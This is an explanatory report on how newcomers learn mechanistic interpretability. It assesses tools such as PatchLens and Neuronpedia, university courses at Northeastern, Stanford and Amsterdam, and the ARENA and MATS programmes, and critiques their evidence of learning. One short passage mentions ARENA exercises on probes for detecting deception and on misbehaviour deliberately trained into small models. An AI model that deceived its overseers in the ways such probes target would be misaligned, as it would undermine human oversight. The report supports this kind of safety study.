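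According to the notes, the pattern could also arise because the model's final scoring step learned mostly from English text and so might turn almost any activation into an English word. Workbench lets a student reproduce the pattern without programming, but the student still has to design an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. In another exercise, students compare models of different sizes on puns, because a small model may never complete "I used to be a banker, but I lost" with "interest". Here, access to a large hosted model directly helps a beginner.

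There seems to be no user study of Workbench itself. The closest evidence comes from PatchLens, the drag-and-drop tool from the Colosseum experiment. PatchLens also runs on NDIF and offers models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

Lincroft and colleagues first tried a complete version of the tool on ten philosophy graduate students, who had two hours, a worksheet and a short introduction from an instructor. The nine who filled in a standard usability questionnaire gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The students couldn't find their way around without outside guidance, so the team built in a walkthrough. Later versions also offer hints that start with where to look and end with a working set-up the user can load.

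The main trial compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each used one of the tools in a session of about an hour, which included surveys and a 13-question multiple-choice quiz.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
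| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

The quiz results were inconclusive about which tool taught more. Transformer Explainer led by 1.22 questions, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 2.2. Dropping one question that relied on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't use, narrows the gap to 0.91. Still, Transformer Explainer led in every version of the analysis, so PatchLens almost certainly has no large advantage in teaching general facts about language models.

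The quiz also had to be fair to both groups, so it covered only what both tools could teach, such as how a model produces one token at a time. It did not test whether participants could explain what a successful patch shows. One PatchLens participant wrote that they had spent a lot of time on the dragging step and didn't think it had ever worked. The trial shows that people with no AI training can run these methods on a model with 70 billion weights, but not that they understand the results.

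The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. The design of the tools explains some of this. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already entered, while PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. Each unit of the PatchLens tutorial also suggests a prompt for users to write themselves.

Many of the new prompts closely followed the tutorial's examples. One example, which begins "Earlier I told you my favorite color", tests whether the model remembers earlier conversations. Participants wrote versions about pets and their mother's name. In the team's earlier workshop, philosophy students had struggled mainly with designing experiments. A question template seems to make it easier to start designing one, although varying the template's content is still far from testing a general claim.

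PatchLens users may also have left overconfident. Their self-ratings were higher than their quiz results on six of nine learning objectives, compared with one of nine in the other group. Each rating was a single answer on a five-point scale, so the comparison is rough.

The study was not fully independent of NDIF. According to its team page, NDIF employs three of the five PatchLens researchers, and one of the creators of Transformer Explainer sits on its advisory board. However, the PatchLens team published a quiz result that favoured Transformer Explainer. The result suggests that learners might do better to study the architecture before intervening on it, but the trial did not test that order.

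### Neuronpedia and ELIA

Neuronpedia, an open-source site founded by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, is the main place to explore sparse autoencoders without training one. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions in models' activations by description, or enter text to see which ones respond. They can also steer a model without code by strengthening a feature and seeing how the model's answer changes. A graph tool traces which features influenced a prediction.

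Neuronpedia's models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B. Its October 2026 list also includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a lighter relative of V4-Pro, but doesn't show which tools work with it. Circuit graphs are available mainly for much smaller models, such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia recommends that newcomers use an older set of demonstrations on Gemma 2 rather than its *Gemma Scope 2*, which explores safety-related features in a model with 27 billion weights.

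AI models write many of the feature labels, and a beginner may not notice when a label is poor. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that they applied the usual labelling method to a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. It produced labels such as "snippets of code", which would be true of almost everything the model reads. After the team wrote a new method for Python, the labels became more specific, such as "for loop and its iterable".

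Lin and colleagues also feature projects by newcomers. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning interpretability from a course, built a tool for repeating published experiments on other models. He used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts on six open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a technique from systems biology to circuit graphs. These examples show what a motivated newcomer can do, but Lin and colleagues chose them because they were impressive. There seems to be no controlled study of what people learn from Neuronpedia.

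Another approach is to have a second AI model explain the charts. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that analyses OLMo-2 7B. It charts which words in the prompt influenced the answer, which known type of task the prompt resembles, and which features were active as the model produced the answer. A larger model that can read images then explains each chart.

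The application checks these explanations automatically, and 628 of 667 claims passed, but passing doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct. One explanation gave the word "The" an influence score of 0.16 and added that it "set the formal tone". The checker marked the claim as verified because 0.16 was above its threshold, but the score isn't evidence about tone.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each type of analysis. Novices got 95 percent right, students with some experience of language models 98 percent, and the most experienced 100 percent. The researchers took the small, statistically insignificant differences as a sign that the explanations had helped novices catch up.

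But the questions were too easy to separate novices from experts, and no group used the application without the explanations. Novices might have done just as well with the charts alone. In interviews, students said the main circuit graph showed too much at once, and they often relied on the person running the session for context.

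## Case reports from university courses

The trials of PatchLens and Transformer Explainer gave each participant an hour or less with a tool. A university course lasts a month or a whole term, long enough for a beginner to get from a first patching experiment to a piece of research. Universities publish syllabuses, class notes and project instructions for these courses but rarely results, so there is much better evidence of what lecturers teach than of what students learn.

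### The national training plan

In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the $9 million grant that founded the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* reproduces the official description, which lists a computing service, a software library and a nationwide training programme in interpretability. Northeastern was to develop the training with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, and to offer online modules, course materials and in-person workshops at several sites.

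According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the workshops would draw on the university's eight US campuses. Attendees would then advise colleagues at their own institutions, so a college without an interpretability group would at least have someone to ask.

The award runs until April 2028. By August 2025 the NSF had committed $6.2 million, up from $1.6 million at the start. The money pays for the computing service and the software as well as the training. Neither the award description nor the university's announcement gives a target number of workshops or students, so it is hard to judge whether the training is on schedule.

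The online part is easier to trace. In August 2025, NDIF announced a weekly series of research talks on its YouTube channel. Bau's interpretability course at Northeastern has a public website with slides, notebooks and many of the lecture videos, the closest thing so far to the promised course materials.

In-person training is less well documented. NDIF's *Get Involved* lists one workshop, for undergraduate and graduate students. The list is probably incomplete, because Lincroft and colleagues also taught two groups of philosophy students at a summer school. NDIF employs an outreach manager, but there seems to be no public account of what the colleges in the network have taught or how many of their students took part.

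Interest in the subject has grown quickly around Boston, whether or not the grant contributed. In August 2025, Northeastern hosted the second New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, which welcomed everyone from graduate students to established experts (NEMI, 2025). Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) reports that the next one drew over 100 submissions and nearly 300 people, some from California, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The sponsors were Goodfire and the Enigma Project, a neuroscience and AI initiative based at Stanford. Students in New England can now present a first project to experienced researchers close to home. The grant promised similar opportunities for the rest of the country, where they are harder to find.

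### A term of Neural Mechanics

Neural Mechanics, which Bau taught at Northeastern University in spring 2026, is the most fully documented course. Each team of about three has a computer science student, a doctoral student from another field and a laboratory mentor. The team has one term to find out how a language model represents a concept from the doctoral student's field. Northeastern's suggested concepts include burden of proof in law, politeness strategies in linguistics, conservation laws in physics and harmonic relationships in music.

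Interpretability researchers have good instincts about which questions matter for AI safety but poor ones about medicine or law, so teams rely on the outside expert to pick a concept worth studying. Teams then check whether their questions are feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant, five criteria borrowed from clinical research.

Students in the Northeastern University course attend two 100-minute classes each week. The Tuesday class covers a method, and on most Thursdays teams show what they have done with it. Something is due almost every week. The table below lists the nine weeks of methods, and its third column applies each method to puns, a recurring example in the course materials.

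| Week | Method | A question it could answer about puns | Work due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logit lens | At which layer does the punchline first appear? | Project pitch |
| 2 | Steering | Can adding a direction make the model pun? | First plots |
| 3 | Evaluation | Which models understand puns at all? | Test results and choice of models |
| 4 | Geometry of representations | Do puns and plain sentences form separate clusters? | Interactive charts |
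| 5 | Activation patching | Which layer and token carry the double meaning? | Patching experiments; start of the paper |
| 6 | Probes | Can a classifier recognise a pun from the activations? | A trained probe |
| 7 | Attribution | Which words in the set-up affected the answer? | Draft introduction |
| 8 | Circuits | Which components work together, and in what order? | Circuit analysis |
| 9 | Training dynamics and self-description | When during training did the ability appear? | Further experiments to confirm the result |

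After that came a feedback day, a class on how to write a paper, peer review, guest lectures and two rounds of presentations. Teams showed their first plots on 22 January and had to submit a complete draft by the second week of April, so they had about eleven weeks to do the research while still learning the methods. The final paper was due on 22 April.

In Northeastern University's *Prologue*, Bau explains that he put tools useful for exploring early so that students could start real research straight away, and left methods that take more investment, such as circuit discovery, until students had some intuition. He also had a personal motive. When he asked an AI coding agent to improve a web page that draws fractals, the code grew from 780 lines to more than 18,500, and although it worked beautifully, he understood perhaps a tenth of it.

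### Teaching the design of experiments

Much of the course teaches students to turn a question into an experiment that could support a general claim, which the philosophy students at the summer school failed at. In the week on evaluation, students learn that they need a set of test items whose answers come at a known token, because they have to choose a token position to apply patching, probes or the logit lens. Multiple-choice questions work, and so do sentences that stop just before the crucial word.

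The notes from Northeastern University suggest asking Claude to write more than 500 items that end in a yes-or-no question about whether a sentence is a pun, then keeping 200 or more good ones. They warn that a model scoring 85 percent may be no better than one scoring 83. With 200 items, the two scores differ by four questions, and the margin of error for a score of 85 percent is about plus or minus 5 percentage points.

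The class on probes covers how they go wrong. Its reading list includes work on control tasks, in which the researcher trains a second probe on arbitrary labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, then probes of this kind can memorise their labels, and the first probe's high score is weak evidence about the model. A student who had learned only how to train a probe would probably report that score as a discovery.

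Grading follows the same priorities. Students do well if they investigate their concept rigorously, even if the result is negative. This matters in such a short course because a team that finds in week 8 that its effect has disappeared has no time to start again.

### Which models the students used

The course doesn't require a particular model. For the first methods class, *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (Bau, 2026) had students put access keys for NDIF and Hugging Face, the site that distributes most open models, into a Google notebook. They could then use a laptop to run experiments on the models that NDIF hosts. Students could also use Workbench, where an exercise from Northeastern University suggests a multilingual model such as Llama-2.

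Access to larger models mattered for at least one project. In a class that Bau Lab (2026) recorded on 27 January, a presenter showed signs that a model's middle layers represented the idea of power before the prompt mentioned it. The effect did not appear in smaller models, so the presenter demonstrated it on larger Llama models in Workbench. This was an early observation, presumably from the logit lens, and could easily be an artefact. But a team with only a laptop would have looked at a small model, found nothing and reasonably picked another concept.

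This is still some way from frontier-scale work, since the models NDIF keeps loaded are far smaller than the largest open ones. NDIF also handles the engineering, so students on the course learn to design and run experiments but not to load the models. A laboratory that trains its own models may need people who can do both.

### Papers and learning outcomes

Teams were supposed to aim to publish at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the leading machine learning conferences. The course website listed no finished papers in June 2026, but that was early, because authors usually submit to NeurIPS in May and hear back in September. There still seems to be no public list of papers from the course, so it is unclear how many teams published.

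One member of each team already works in Bau's laboratory and knows the methods, so even with a list, an outsider couldn't tell from a team's published paper, even a good one, whether the philosopher or the linguist could now run such a study without help.

The course website also invited students to join a study "evaluating course learning outcomes", but Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes only one interview of 15 to 30 minutes about participants' research, their experience with interpretability methods and their difficulties. The NDIF grant pays for the study, and Lincroft is one of the investigators. Interviews like these are a good way to find out where the tools frustrate people, but they include no test of knowledge before or after the course. No results specific to the course seem to have been published.

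Another study at Northeastern comes closer to measuring teaching. In July 2026 the university recruited staff and students with no AI background for 90-minute workshops on how language models predict text and why some prompting techniques work. According to Northeastern University's *Lunch and Learn* (2026), the three sessions, held on consecutive days, covered the same ideas with different tools or activities, and participants filled in short surveys. Each approach was used in only one session, so differences in the group or the instructor's performance could be mistaken for effects of the tool. People who chose a day to fit their timetable may also have differed in other ways. Any published results will be about general understanding of language models, which is far short of the ability to do interpretability research.

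### Domain experts with and without programmers

Neural Mechanics pairs domain experts with people who can program, but it still requires linear algebra and PyTorch, among other prerequisites, with no stated exception for doctoral students from other fields. A historian who meets these requirements has already done a good deal of computer science, so the course may be widening the range of research questions more than the range of people involved.

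The summer school gives some idea of what happens when domain experts work without a technical partner. The thirteen philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' first workshop had trouble with programming as well as experiment design. They had to read function signatures and chain Python calls even for simple questions. One student produced so many variants of a prompt that they could not look at all the graphs, a problem a programmer could have fixed in minutes. Ten of the thirteen also had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the standard way to display logit lens results, which a computer science lecturer might not think to explain.

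Other difficulties had less to do with code. The students were using a base model, which only continues text, and several doubted that anything they learned from it applied to the chatbots they cared about. Several said they had wanted to intervene in the model as well as observe it. Some also attributed their trust in the logit lens to conversations with the instructors rather than to its output. This is a concern for any course built around mentors, because students may leave with their mentor's opinion of a method and no way to check it.

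The same workshop shows why students' own ratings are a poor measure of learning. Most participants said they understood text generation better than before. Some also became more confident in explaining it, but those who had started out most confident became less so. One participant with a computer science background wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues read this as a healthy correction, since the same people were making competent observations. That may be right, but the most confident students also had the most room to drop, and in a group of thirteen some of the pattern could be chance. Either way, a survey that asked only about confidence could have made a useful workshop look like a failure.

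Dividing the work within a team seems like a sensible response to most of these problems. The domain expert supplies the question, the programmer handles the notebook and the mentor spots bad prompts. Nobody seems to have compared such teams with domain experts who learn to program, or with programmers who read up on a new field. Teams may produce better papers sooner but leave the domain expert dependent on the others.

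### Stanford's shortage of mentors

Stanford first offered its own course, CS221M, in spring 2026. One of its instructors works at Goodfire, and the guest lecturers included Bau, Nanda and Lindsey. More than 200 people applied. Stanford added places but said that limits on staff, project mentors and computing power kept it from adding more. It generally did not allow auditing, though anyone could attend the guest lectures. Lectures in the first half of the course were not recorded, but the staff said they would try to make most of the materials public.

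More than 200 applications for a new and fairly technical course is strong evidence of interest among Stanford's students. Unmet demand is harder to estimate because Stanford has not published how many students it admitted, and applying takes little effort.

The final project, which makes up 75 percent of the grade, shows how the number of mentors limits enrollment. According to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, students work in groups of two or three, each with a mentor who is a doctoral or industry researcher in the field. Two hundred students would form between 67 and 100 groups, and few universities could find that many qualified mentors. Neural Mechanics uses even more mentors per student, with about one laboratory member for every two learners. Because training a mentor takes years, mentoring is harder to expand than a shared computing service, which can serve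 more students by adding GPUs.

Stanford's project also asks for less original work. Students choose a published paper, re-implement one key figure and write an explanation of it. The staff check whether the group reproduced the figure and whether another student on the course could follow the code and reasoning. They don't ask for a full replication, because most interpretability papers come with their own code.

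Replicating a published result has a large advantage for beginners over pursuing an original question. A student whose patch has no effect can compare it with the published figure and see that something is wrong, whereas a team at Northeastern in the same position has only its mentor to ask. However, students who choose from the existing literature will often end up working on small models, because most published work uses them. They also work mostly from an experiment that is already designed, so they get little practice in experiment design, the skill that the philosophy students lacked, although the course spends a class on designing the contrasting prompts that patching needs.

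Oversubscribed courses could also collect evidence of how much their students learn, which all these courses lack. A university could admit qualified applicants by lottery, then give everyone, admitted or not, the same task at the end of term, such as deciding what a failed patch shows. The difference between the two groups' results would be a fair estimate of the course's effect. That effect might be smaller than lecturers expect, because motivated applicants who miss out can read the same papers and work through the same public notebooks. No course seems to have tried this.

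### Shorter and cheaper formats

A four-week project course at the University of Amsterdam lowers the entry requirements much further. Carcassi, in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, asks only for some knowledge of Python. The course is worth 6 European credits, or roughly 160 hours of work. Students spend the first week on lectures and paper presentations, then work in groups for three weeks, applying existing libraries for patching, circuit-finding and sparse autoencoders and meeting the lecturer once a week. Carcassi says the goal is to apply the techniques, not to understand them in detail.

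All the groups study the same small model. Carcassi planned to use one trained on data from a small, well-defined world such as a maze, so that he would have some idea in advance of what might be inside it. A model that has learned mazes probably has some representation of walls and positions, so a group that finds neither has reason to look again. At the end, the groups compare their independent findings. If two groups using different methods find the same thing, that is a form of replication that takes no mentor time.

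The drawback is that students work with models unlike the ones that interest most people. They learn what the methods do, but they never have to find a concept in a model whose training data nobody has fully described, as they usually would with a large open-weight model.

A weekly reading group at Berkeley in spring 2026 needed no computing power. A statistician, a philosopher and a doctoral student in statistics organised it. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) requires only that participants be comfortable reading technical machine learning papers and have a background in a relevant field such as philosophy or statistics. At each meeting, one member presented one or two papers for 45 minutes and the group discussed them. A limited number of participants could earn credit by attending and doing a group project.

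The Berkeley group aimed to teach people to tell strong interpretability evidence from weak. Its reading list runs from early work on circuits to Anthropic's circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and includes the December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse-engineering. Participants therefore read about closed commercial models that they could not have examined in any of the hands-on courses.

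Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is a seminar with a similar purpose but a larger practical component. Byron Wallace, one of the leaders of the NDIF project, taught it in the same term as Neural Mechanics. For each paper, one student summarises it, another argues for its strengths and a third criticises it. The reading includes research that found interpretable features by applying sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. This shows students that interpretable features alone are not enough to establish what a model has learned. The second half of the course covers experiments on whether explanations help the people who use AI systems. Half the grade depends on a small-group research project.

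Teaching reading and criticism takes few resources, and a lecturer can do it for sixty people as easily as for six. These skills may also be more useful to a lawyer or policy adviser than the ability to run a patching experiment. Someone who wants to do interpretability research would still need to practise on a model, and the philosophy students' experience suggests that most of the difficulty starts there.

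### Copying the courses elsewhere

These courses all took place at well-resourced universities in the United States or the Netherlands, and even Stanford ran short of computing power and mentors. Their public materials can be used elsewhere. For example, a lecturer in Nairobi could already teach from Bau's slides and notebooks and run many of the exercises on a small model with a free GPU from Google.

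Adopting these courses elsewhere does not provide access to large models. Without a US partner, the class in Nairobi could not run its experiments on the models that NDIF hosts, and its teams would not include laboratory members, as each of Bau's teams does. The Amsterdam format would be the easiest to reproduce, since it needs one lecturer, one small model and students who know some Python.

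## Surveys and admissions records from bootcamps and fellowships

Universities have published little about what their interpretability students learned. Bootcamps and fellowships publish more, including how many people applied, how participants rated their skills before and after, and who found work in the field. The organisers collect these figures themselves, they select participants from a much larger pool of applicants, and their funders are among the readers.

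### ARENA

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a London bootcamp that teaches the engineering behind AI safety research. It opens with an optional week on neural networks. The next three weeks cover transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes), and evaluations. Participants spend the last week on a project. On a typical day, they attend a morning lecture, then do coding exercises in pairs while teaching assistants answer questions.

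ARENA advertised about 30 places for its ninth round, in October and November 2026. It asked for good Python skills and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and screened applicants with a form, a coding test and an interview. It pays for travel, visas, housing and meals but offers no stipend, so anyone with rent to pay at home needs savings or an employer who will hold their job for five weeks.

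ARENA's staff write an impact report after each round. The table compares ARENA 6.0, ARENA 7.0 and ARENA 8.0. Each rating is the average score out of 10 that participants gave themselves.

| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| People who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability skill, before and after | 3.7, 6.1 | 3.7, 7.0 | 3.7, 6.4 |
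| Confidence in identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2, 7.9 | 4.2, 8.7 | 4.3, 7.9 |
| Guessed weeks to learn the interpretability material alone | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Guessed weeks to learn all the taught material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

ARENA's report on its latest round gives the number of people accepted as 30 in the summary and 35 in the section on selection. The second figure fits the rest of the report, because 8 of the 35 could not come and 27 people started, one of whom left partway through. If 35 is correct, ARENA accepted about 6 percent of applicants, compared with 9 percent for ARENA 7.0 and 11 percent for ARENA 6.0. Applications doubled in nine months while the number of places stayed the same.

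### What the self-ratings measure

The interpretability rating rose by 2.7 points in ARENA 8.0, less than the ratings for reinforcement learning (3.0 to 6.0) and evaluations (3.7 to 7.3) did. Several participants found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and some reported getting through only about half of the material. The week was still the most popular, as it had been in ARENA 7.0.

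As with the philosophy students, learning more can change how people judge their own skill. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 pointed out that they had not known at the start how much they had to learn, so their first ratings were too high and the published gain was too small. ARENA then began asking people at the end of the course how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, they split about evenly between too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and two said too high. If those recollections are correct, the gain in 8.0 is a little exaggerated.

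Self-ratings are even less useful for comparing one round with another. On arrival, the ARENA 8.0 group rated its knowledge of neural networks at 5.7, compared with 6.2 for the 7.0 group and 6.8 for the 6.0 group, although ARENA had chosen the 8.0 group from twice as many applicants as the 6.0 group. ARENA attributes this to the many doctoral researchers from other fields in the 8.0 group, who were unusually aware of what they didn't know. This is plausible, but it would mean that the scores reflect modesty as well as skill, both before and after the course.

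Self-ratings are somewhat more informative when the question is specific. When ARENA asked participants about building a one-layer transformer from scratch, their average confidence rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves a 10. Someone could check these ratings in an afternoon by asking participants to build one. ARENA tests applicants' coding before admitting them but reports no test at the end.

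The estimate of 9.6 weeks for learning alone is the sum of participants' guesses for the four taught weeks (2.6, 2.4, 3.3 and 1.3). It leaves out the project, so it should be compared with four weeks of teaching rather than the whole five-week bootcamp. On that basis, ARENA taught the material about 2.4 times as fast as participants thought they could have learned it alone. But they were guessing about something they hadn't done. One wrote that the main benefit was structure and motivation, more than speed, and another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. Without ARENA, people like them would probably have given up partway, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

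The job outcomes are easy to mistake for effects of the bootcamp. Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA says all six had their offers before the bootcamp began. Eight of the 26 came from AI safety work or fellowships. The bootcamp's clearest contribution by the last day was two hiring processes that began because the participants were at ARENA or in its shared office. More may follow, since another eight people were applying for jobs.

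ARENA could build a small comparison group from the people it accepted who could not attend, eight for 8.0 and nine for 7.0. They had passed the same coding test and interview as the participants, so staff could have sent them the same surveys and compared their progress. Seventeen people are too few for firm conclusions, and some will have stayed away because they had found something better. But a funder would still learn more from a rough comparison than from another average out of 10.

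### The models in ARENA's exercises

ARENA participants do nearly all their interpretability work on small models. In the first exercises, they build their own GPT-2 and then reproduce the indirect object identification ("John and Mary") circuit. Several optional sets use networks trained for a single task, such as checking brackets, doing modular arithmetic or playing Othello.

*I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) describes working through the curriculum's exercises alone on an Apple computer. The interpretability exercises ran without trouble, and the smallest didn't need a GPU. The set on sparse autoencoders uses GPT-2 and larger models from Google's Gemma family, and Kaieda suggests that people who are short of memory skip the Gemma parts or rent a GPU. Even the largest Gemma models are far from frontier scale. Most of Kaieda's difficulties came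 from losing track of how PyTorch code rearranges the dimensions of a table of numbers, and had little to do with hardware or mathematics.

In early 2026 ARENA added much more material on problems closer to those AI labs now care about. Its founder, Callum McDougall, announced exercises on probes for detecting deception, graphs showing which features influenced an answer, models' written reasoning, and misbehaviour that researchers had trained into small models. Some address the weakness seen among the philosophy students. One, for example, presents a failed steering experiment and asks the learner to work out why it failed.

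ARENA participants work with frontier models only through prompts and responses. In the evaluations week, they write tests for current models and build agents on top of them, and one of the new exercise sets has an AI system probe another through a long conversation. Someone who finishes ARENA will have studied the internals of small models but will still need to learn how to do this with a large one.

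Shorter bootcamps use the same exercises. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes a two-week course in the summer of 2025 in which people new to interpretability built GPT-2 small and replicated published papers. CAMBRIA is a similar bootcamp in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Neither seems to have published ratings like ARENA's.

### MATS and its alumni

ARENA teaches known methods, and its graduates often apply next to MATS, a fellowship. MATS fellows spend about ten weeks or more on original research in AI safety, with a mentor who has usually published in the field. They also saw Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on patching nine months before it was made public. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Its mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several non-profit organisations.

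In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. MATS reported that, of the 72 people who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making models do what people intend) or in the related field of controlling AI systems, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently.

The response rate was 46 percent, so about 85 of some 157 alumni did not answer. The true share working in the field could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of those 85 did, to 90 percent, if all of them did. People who had left the field probably had less reason to fill in a form from MATS, so the true share is more likely to be below 78 percent than above it. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it reported 446 fellows to date and said about 80 percent of its alumni were working in AI safety.

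The survey measured the fellowship's effects only through respondents' opinions. Since joining MATS, 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research, most often a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Some 78 percent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which could mean anything from slight doubt to near certainty. Only 8 percent said the programme had made the work much better. Asked how MATS had helped them in hiring, 49 percent named research or technical skills and 38 percent named a stronger record to show employers.

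Some replies were unfavourable. One respondent thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another found the programme slightly discouraging overall and left feeling they had no place in AI safety. A third, who had been applying for jobs in the field for years, had begun to wonder whether to continue. These answers suggest that the survey reached some people for whom things had gone badly, but how many such people were among the 85 who did not reply is unknown.

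### How much of MATS is interpretability

MATS covers all of AI safety and has published little about how much of its work is interpretability. The one firm figure comes from its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, when 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors and 52 percent of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability.

Later descriptions suggest that the share has fallen, but they don't include a comparable figure. By the next summer, MATS listed at least four mentors in AI governance alongside its technical streams (the groups around each mentor). The 2026 application form asked people to choose among empirical research, policy, technical governance, theory and computing infrastructure. By then, interpretability was one of several kinds of empirical research. The number of interpretability fellows could still have grown, because the programme has roughly doubled in size since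 2024.

### An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions

The most detailed account of how MATS chooses people is a set of unsigned web pages from May 2026. It draws on application records, mentors' ratings and references, so whoever produced it had access to MATS's internal data. The pages include remarks about saving notes in "project memory" and fixing bugs, which suggest that an AI coding assistant did at least part of the work. Because no named author takes responsibility for the conclusions, they need more checking than the simple counts.

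About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS (MATS, 2026). A language model screened the applications in the first stage and scored the remaining ones in the second. About 600 people reached the third stage, where mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put 63 more people on a waiting list. In summer 2022, it accepted one applicant in three.

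These counts are probably reliable, since they are easy to tally and consistent with MATS's earlier figures. The interpretation sometimes contradicts the data. According to a page on a 2025 alumni survey, fellows name connections and credentials more often than skills as the benefit of the programme, but in the table above that conclusion, "increased research/technical skill" ranks first for MATS with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). Another table puts 100 percent of one 18-person cohort at a frontier laboratory and 94 percent of the same people at an AI safety organisation. Both figures can be true only if nearly all of them had two employers, or if the two categories overlap so much that they mean little.

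The analysis includes a caveat that the 123 survey respondents chose to take part, and it presents their answers as an upper bound on what MATS achieved. If the survey went to everyone who had been through the programme, little more than a quarter replied, a much lower rate than in 2024.

Over three admissions rounds, applicants with higher scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but fellows' scores were unrelated to mentors' later ratings of their work. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight. That may go too far, because mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom had good scores, and small differences within a strong group rarely predict much. Still, the result suggests that a student who already codes well has little to gain from more practice on such tests.

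### Neel Nanda's stream and the company fellowships

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, mentors at MATS but picks his fellows separately. Applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on a small research problem and send in what they found. This is close to the work itself, so it should reveal more than a coding test, and rejected applicants still have a project to show. But it takes two or three days of unpaid work, which is harder to fit in for someone with a full-time job or children.

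*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* describes the rest of the process for the round that began in September 2025. About 32 people joined a five-week online phase. They spent three weeks preparing part-time through reading, talks and short joint projects, then two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda chose about 8 of them, largely based on the sprint, to spend twelve weeks in Berkeley writing papers, again in pairs.

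Nanda reports that all his recent scholars published their paper as joint first authors at a leading machine learning conference. Publication is a much more demanding measure than a self-rating, and other people judge it. But the 8 scholars had passed two rounds of selection that tested exactly this ability, and some of them might have published anyway. The 24 who went home after the sprint would make a good comparison, because they were also strong enough to reach the second stage, had the same five weeks of preparation and missed only the in-person mentoring.

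In late 2024, Anthropic started its Fellows Program, which funds several months of full-time research supervised by its staff. Anthropic told applicants to expect to work mainly with open models and public interfaces, so a fellowship does not by itself give a newcomer access to Claude's activations. Goodfire, which audited Qwen3-32B's neurons, takes on a few fellows to work with its researchers. Neither company seems to have published admissions figures or participant surveys as detailed as those of ARENA and MATS. The most visible results of these fellowships are papers, which don't show what happened to unsuccessful applicants.

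Some people also pass through more than one of these programmes. ARENA lists MATS places among its alumni's achievements, and MATS counts alumni who move on to Anthropic. A student who passes through all three can appear as a success in each organisation's report, so adding up the totals would overstate how many researchers the programmes have trained.

### Are mentors scarcer than computing power?

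People who run these programmes often describe a shortage of mentors as the main limit on growth, and some of the evidence supports this. Stanford turned students away partly because it lacked project mentors. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 72 percent considered mentoring the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of it. The less valuable mentors mostly had little time or little experience of supervising. Nanda gives each pair of fellows an hour and a half a week, which for four pairs comes to 72 hours over the twelve weeks, not counting time on Slack. An experienced researcher with a full-time job can't easily find many more hours.

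Computing costs seem to be less of a problem for MATS fellows. At Nebius's October 2026 prices, $8,000 a month would keep Llama-3.1-70B loaded on two H100s around the clock, with over $1,000 left, which gives a fellow enough hardware to patch a model of that size.

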